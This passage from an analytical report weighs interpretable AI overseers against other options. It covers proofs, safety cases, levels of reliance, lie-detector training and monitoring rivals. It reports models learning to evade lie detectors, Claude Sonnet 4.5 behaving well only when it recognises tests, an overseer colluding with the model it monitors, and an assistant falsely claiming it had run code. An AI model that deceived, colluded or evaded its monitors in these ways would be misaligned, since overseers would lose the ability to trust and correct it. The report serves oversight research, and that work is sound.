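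ARC fully understands a version with 10 parameters that handles lists of two numbers. Its researchers calculated from the weights that the model should make a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They also used their explanation to build a version that never makes a mistake.

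ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the coincidences it leaves unexplained. A weight that happens to have the right sign counts as one bit of surprise, like a coin flip coming up heads, and two numbers that agree to one part in 2,000 count as about 11 bits. The explanation of the 10-parameter model leaves about 40 bits unexplained. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no more than training could have produced by selecting good weights, and it thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

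The largest model that ARC more or less understood had 32 parameters and handled lists of three numbers. The next one it studied closely had 432 parameters, handled lists of ten, and was right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers explained 5 of its 16 neurons. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another records how much the most recent number raised that maximum. But they could not turn these findings into a good estimate of the model's accuracy. They wrote that for most of the larger models in the collection, an estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major breakthrough.

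Steerling-8B has almost 20 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ARC's standard is stricter than most and a developer may need a guarantee about only one behaviour. Even that guarantee would have to rule out interference from the rest of the model.

### Would a readable model be easier to prove things about?

Gross doesn't expect anyone to prove much about deployed models unless developers train them to be more interpretable. If developers of high-stakes systems are willing to do that, he sees no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, though he expects the work to be very difficult.

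Weight sparsity should help with the errors that ruin compact proofs. A proof can ignore a weight of exactly zero, but it has to bound the effect of every small nonzero weight. The main components of Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit have only 32 connections that the circuit does not use, so a proof about closing strings would have to bound the effect of those 32 instead of the thousands that a dense model would have. In AlgZoo's 432-parameter model, the five neurons that ARC explained had few strong connections, and most of the other 11 had more.

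Gross also reports that the non-linear parts of a network are the hardest to compress into a short proof. Proofs might therefore be easier for Pearce and colleagues' bilinear layers, which leave out the usual non-linear function, than for ordinary MLPs.

Some direct evidence suggests that training can make proofs easier. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, penalising the largest error that the verifier could not rule out. This reduced the certified error by about 90 per cent and the average number of active features by 81 per cent, to about 14. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three that they would remain among the strongest after rewording. GPT-2's own instability may be part of the reason, since even a more accurate explanation of an unstable model would be unstable. Replacing a single word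 with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time.

A concept layer allows a modest guarantee without any testing. In Steerling-8B, a named concept's activation is always between 0 and 1, so its direct contribution to a word's score is limited to what its vector gives at full strength. In the invented example of the stolen password, "management approval" at full strength adds 3.0 to the score for "allow" and subtracts 2.5 from the score for "flag". Whatever an attacker writes, this concept can directly shift the difference between the two scores by at most 5.5. But the attacker's text could also activate other concepts or change the remainder, and a limit on those effects would require a proof about the dense transformer underneath.

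### What exactly should a proof rule out?

A guarantee needs a precise definition of failure. Wu and Hilton write the probability they want to estimate as

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], where *x* is drawn from *D*

*M* is the model, *D* is a distribution of inputs, and *C* is a rule that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, *C* only had to check whether the model's top prediction was a particular token. For an overseer, *C* might return 1 if the overseer answers "allow" to a log that shows a listed password leaving the company's network, which a short program can check.

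"Gives honest verdicts" has no definition that a program can check. An overseer is dishonest if it answers "allow" while believing that the action is harmful, but nobody can yet write a program that finds a belief in a network's activations. Comparing the verdict with the truth would test accuracy rather than honesty, and would require a program that can already identify harmful actions.

Wu and Hilton suggest using another model as the rule. To define "writes buggy code", they would ask GPT-4 whether the code contains a bug and count a "yes" as a failure. This is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would be about GPT-4's answers, and buggy code that GPT-4 failed to flag would count as a success. Gross thinks even a weak rule like this could be useful, because a short enough proof would show people why the model being verified satisfies it. They might then see whether its outputs are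 good or only pass GPT-4's check. The proof would have to be understandable to people, which is a much stronger requirement than being checkable by a computer.

ARC's plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour. The definition can be far too slow to use in practice, but it must distinguish between making the world better and making the user think it is better. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem recently and calls it the most neglected part of the programme.

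The distribution *D* raises a similar problem, because nobody can write down how attackers will behave. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to include anything the model might meet. If an attacker makes no input more than *r* times as likely as it is under *D*, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of *r*. But if *D* consists of random text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular message of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. To rule out a failure on every such message, a developer would have to show that the total probability of failure is below that. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be demanding enough that random text could not meet it by accident.

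Proving a narrow property can sometimes rule out many kinds of failure. Gross gives the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this would also show that attackers cannot run arbitrary programs through the browser, because those programs could print. Similarly, a proof that an overseer never accepts approval from outside a fixed list would rule out every trick for making it do so, including ones nobody has thought of.

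For guarantees about behaviour, Gross would generally rather prove things about an AI's output than about the AI itself. An agent could submit its code with a proof that the code meets a specification, and a simple program could check the proof, so no one would have to trust the agent. But someone would still have to write the specification. If it required only that the code remove corrupted test cases, and let the agent define "corrupted", code that discarded every case the new model failed could come with a valid proof.

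## What case would justify relying on such an overseer?

Researchers have so far proved things only about tiny models or narrow properties, so anyone who wants to rely on an overseer soon will have to argue from test results, partial explanations and the safeguards around it. Engineers call a written argument like this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car-making and healthcare, have since adopted them.

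A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this overseer will not let an agent send passwords out of the company". Its writers list the ways the claim could fail, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each one, explaining why the evidence supports it. That explanation is easy to leave out, and Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for giving evidence but no argument for its claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. For a readable overseer, the missing argument would probably be why understanding a circuit lets us conclude that it will flag password theft.

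Critics object that AI developers tend to write the safety case after building the system, and then call the system safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights are only one step. This criticism somewhat favours interpretable-by-design models, because choosing a readable architecture is a design decision that developers can cite in a safety case.

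### What developers have tried

Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined a case based on interpretability in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). Researchers would look inside a model for features of "high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If those features activated more than a handful of times in use, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. To check the method, one team would build a misaligned model and try to get it past the tests. Grosse wrote that none of his sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

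In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find a feature that, by definition, hardly ever activates, such as one for an overseer colluding with the model it monitors. Researchers could provoke the feature by making a model misbehave, but they would have to assume that the feature looks the same in a real case. Someone replying on behalf of the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested looking for circuits or combinations of features instead.

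Anthropic has since written a full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. In another risk report, Anthropic relies on its belief that the model is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. That belief becomes harder to justify as models improve, and using an overseer whose workings people understand could be one way to avoid relying on it.

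### Adding flags to existing checks

Relying on an overseer requires a stronger case when its mistakes could do more harm. No published proposal sets out requirements for a readable overseer at different levels of reliance. In the lists below, "published" marks a requirement from a named proposal, and "inference" marks one reasoned from the evidence on readable models.

A company relies on the overseer least when it only adds the overseer's flags to its existing checks. Every action still goes through those checks, so if the overseer misses a theft, the company is no worse off than before.

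- *Competence* (inference): the overseer catches harmful actions that the existing checks miss, without swamping reviewers with false alarms.
- *Coverage* (inference): there is no minimum, because an unexplained flag can still be worth investigating.
- *Faithfulness* (inference): reviewers judge flagged actions more accurately with the overseer's explanations than without them.
- *Records* (published): Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call for a permanent log that links each decision to the circuits behind it.

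An overseer's overall catch rate can be a misleading measure of how much it adds to existing checks. Suppose those checks catch 90 of 100 planted attacks and the new overseer catches 50. If its catches are unrelated to theirs, it will find about five of the ten attacks they missed, but if it recognises only obvious attacks that they also catch, it will find none.

The main danger is that reviewers become less careful. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites an experiment in which people trusted transparent models too much and were less able to correct the models' mistakes. A company would therefore have to confirm that its old checks still work as well as before. With that precaution, a small readable classifier that looks for passwords in outgoing messages could plausibly meet this standard now.

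### Deciding what people see

At the next level, nobody looks at an action unless the overseer flags it, so nobody catches what it misses. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that supports both arrangements for probes on live models. Some probes only observe, while others can stop the model's output. Developers who use the second kind must decide whether output goes through or stops when the probe fails, and they should state their choice in the safety case.

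*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a two-part case for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Developers first show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its steps, then use the monitor to catch those steps. The same structure could work for a readable overseer:

- *Limits on the agent* (inference, adapted from the roadmap): the agent cannot do serious harm through actions that the overseer is unable to judge, for example because fixed rules block unapproved hosts.
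- *Competence* (published): a separate team tries to get harmful behaviour past the checks, as in Grosse's sketch.
- *Competence* (inference): the attackers can read the overseer's explanations, and the false-alarm rate is low enough for how rare real attacks are.
- *Coverage* (inference): developers can explain what makes the overseer allow an action, and a person reviews any verdict that depends on the unexplained remainder.
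- *Faithfulness* (inference): when developers change a named concept or circuit on real logs, the verdict changes as the explanation predicts.

The coverage rule is easy to apply to a model with a concept layer, but it is not enough. In the invented stolen-password example, removing the remainder would still leave "allow" ahead of "flag" by 2.1 to 1.3, so the rule would not send the log to a person. A second rule could send a person any log whose verdict would change without the concept "management approval". Developers would think of that rule only if they already knew false approval was a danger.

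People should also check a random sample of the actions that the overseer allows. If they check 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can rule out only harm rates above about 0.1 per cent, so there could still be 1,000 harmful actions in every million allowed. The sample can reveal a badly broken overseer, but most of the justification for relying on one would have to come from meeting the other requirements. No readable language model has yet had the tests that would show whether it meets those requirements.

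### Training other models

A model trained on an overseer's verdicts learns whatever earns good verdicts, including behavior the overseer approves by mistake. The most relevant evidence comes from lie detectors, which are probes meant to detect deception from a model's activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested them, as did a larger study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.

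In both studies, a detector screened pairs of answers, one true and one deceptive. Answers that it flagged went to a simulated expert who preferred the truth, and the rest went to a simulated cheap reviewer who fell for plausible lies. As a result, a lie that escaped the detector beat the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a flagged lie only 12 per cent. These choices trained a model to score answers, and in the main method those scores trained the final model. If the detector catches a share *c* of lies, the chance that a lie beats the truth is

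0.73(1 − *c*) + 0.12*c*

At *c* = 0.7 this is about 0.30, so the truthful answer wins about 70 per cent of the comparisons. Yet in the 2025 study, when the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, one training method produced models that lied in answer to the overwhelming majority of questions. The models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. A second training method was much less affected.

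Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the problem shrinks in larger models. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies in the original data, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14 per cent from one with 405 billion. They counted a lie as detected only if the detector was almost certain, which raises both figures. Even so, a catch rate measured before training is a poor guide to what will get past the detector afterwards.

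A case at this level would need to show:

- *Competence* (inference): the overseer catches nearly all bad outputs from the model in training, and developers measure this again as the model changes.
- *Coverage* (inference): almost no verdict depends on the unexplained remainder, because training will find and exploit any part of the overseer that rewards bad behaviour.
- *Faithfulness* (published): developers keep some measurements out of training, a precaution in Grosse's sketches, so that they can tell whether the trained model has improved or has learned to please the overseer.

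No readable overseer is close to meeting these requirements. An opaque one would not meet them either, since nobody could establish its coverage.

### The rivals

A developer choosing an overseer today would compare a readable model with three alternatives. One of these, a capable dense model, has the best evidence of competence, including Claude Fable 5's results on the physics solutions and OpenAI's experience of monitoring its own coding agents. But nobody knows why a dense overseer allows an action, so the case for relying on one has to rest almost entirely on tests.

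Probes need less compute because they reuse activations the watched model already computes. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' main experiments, detectors that were set to catch 90 per cent of lies wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of truthful answers in every model above 1 billion parameters. When the researchers trained the detectors on a different dataset, the false-alarm rate for Qwen models rose above 30 per cent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A probe is usually a simple weighted sum, but its inputs come from a dense network, so it is about as transparent as a concept layer on top of a dense transformer.

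The newest alternative is to train a model to report on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, from November 2026, describes adding a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the model does in its usual role as an assistant, and training rewards answers that match the assistant's behaviour. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the claim was false.

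The researchers compared the observer with other methods on tests of sycophancy, lying, reward hacking and similar behaviour. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Separate, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
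| Model that answers questions from activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

These are good results, but the study covered one model and had only 40 examples of reward hacking. When the methods reasoned before answering, the observer only matched the separate model. A score of 0.907 may also be far too low for rare harms. If the suspicion scores for good and bad transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good transcripts would catch about 32 per cent of bad ones, and one that wrongly flags 0.01 per cent would catch about 3 per cent.

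The observer's accuracy seems to come partly from sharing the assistant's weights, since two larger models trained on the same questions without those weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the researchers acknowledge that, because the weights are shared, the observer might also become misaligned if the assistant did. They advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

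On current evidence, a developer who needs broad oversight now should use a capable dense model, add probes, and treat self-reports as another source of flags. A readable model could add flags on narrow tasks. Its advantage over a dense model might be that it can rule out failures that tests would miss, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at a useful scale.

### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks researchers should judge their methods by this kind of comparison. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task and trying the simplest methods first. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a real safety goal.

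Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, in which the field had invested heavily, did no better than this simple method.

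The team also found that, contrary to its expectations, a classifier built from a sparse autoencoder's readable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data. This counts against readable overseers, but the features came from dense models that were already trained, so the result does not settle how a model built to be readable would perform. Developers should still test for robustness instead of assuming that it comes with readability.

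Critics worry about what this approach leaves out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers must beat methods that don't carry the same extra burdens, so only work that wins the comparison survives, even if it explains nothing. A commenter on the team's post said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity and accepts that work on new architectures needs longer to show results.

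Usefulness on real tasks is the right standard for an overseer that only adds flags. It is less adequate at the higher levels because, as the team itself notes, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Orgad and colleagues also want to judge interpretability by what it lets people do, but they doubt that anyone can check a model for backdoors through outside testing alone.

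### Is running the model enough?

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system, but that being able to run the system at will is both necessary and sufficient. He treats trust as a user's prediction of how likely the system is to fulfil a contract, in which the user specifies what inputs the system will receive and what counts as success. Anyone who can run the system on any input can gather evidence for this prediction without looking inside, just as doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Reading a complicated system's internals is not enough, because even programmers who have studied their code still test it.

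Shen's claim that interpretability is insufficient is convincing, so every level of reliance above requires tests as well as explanations. His claim that it is unnecessary is true in principle, for someone with unlimited time. But he accepts that testing can take enormous effort in practice, and even then it is likely to miss very rare failures and backdoors with secret triggers. He also concedes that interpretability can need less data and is especially good at exposing limitations. If people can see that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, they can predict that it will fail when there is no spoon.

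A model that recognises tests causes a different problem. Shen assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. A model that behaves well only in tests does not violate this assumption, because it can tell test inputs from real ones. Testers could discover the bad behaviour by running the model on real inputs, but they do not have those inputs in advance. Ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong answer until researchers changed its activations. The researchers then had to run the altered model to get the 8 per cent figure, so they needed access to both its activations and its outputs.

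Overseers are easier to test realistically than agents, because developers can insert a fake attack into a real log. In the discussion of *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, one participant noted that a model used far more often than it is tested can treat any given input as real. For a treacherous overseer, though, the inputs that matter are the ones that contain attacks. Suppose developers test an overseer on 10,000 logs that all contain convincing fake attacks, then use it on 100 million real logs, 100 of which contain attacks. Tests make up only 0.01 per cent of the logs it sees but 99 per cent of the attacks, so an overseer that let attacks through would almost certainly get caught.

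This is a strong argument for testing overseers by running them, whether or not they are readable. Such testing works only if the fake attacks resemble real ones, and developers cannot imitate an attack nobody has thought of.

### What would void the case?

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case has to be kept up to date for as long as the system is in use. Three kinds of change would void the case for a readable overseer until its developers repeated some of the tests.

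The first is further training, even for an unrelated purpose. Instruction training nearly doubled the overlap between Steerling-8B's named and unnamed concepts. Adding the observer to Qwen3.6-27B also changed the assistant, raising the score for simply asking it from 0.776 to 0.892. Another change could make a model harder to monitor. Sengupta and colleagues propose standard tests that certifiers can repeat on each version to check that its circuits still behave the same way. Developers would also have to repeat the attacks on the overseer and the tests of rare skills.

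A new kind of input, such as logs in another language, much longer logs, or logs from a new agent, can invalidate the case even if the overseer's weights stay the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on answers written by people and other models, then used them on answers that the watched model had written itself. At high catch rates, the detectors for a model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Some probes work better on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes one that detects when a model mixes up information in its prompt. On average, it kept its advantage over the model's own confidence with new vocabulary and new distracting text. Nobody can tell in advance whether a detector will keep working, so developers would need to measure misses and false alarms again on the new inputs. They would also have to check that the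 circuits they know about still determine the verdicts, though they would not have to trace every circuit again.

The third is choosing a model for how good its explanations look. The obvious way to do this is to train on the explanations, but selecting among trained copies can also mislead people. Suppose a design's explanations are false, but each trained copy has a 5 per cent chance of passing a faithfulness test by luck. If a developer trains 20 copies, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the developer will naturally choose one that does. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model fails under scrutiny. To restore the case, the developer would have to report how many copies there were and retest the chosen one with logs and interventions that weren't used to choose it.
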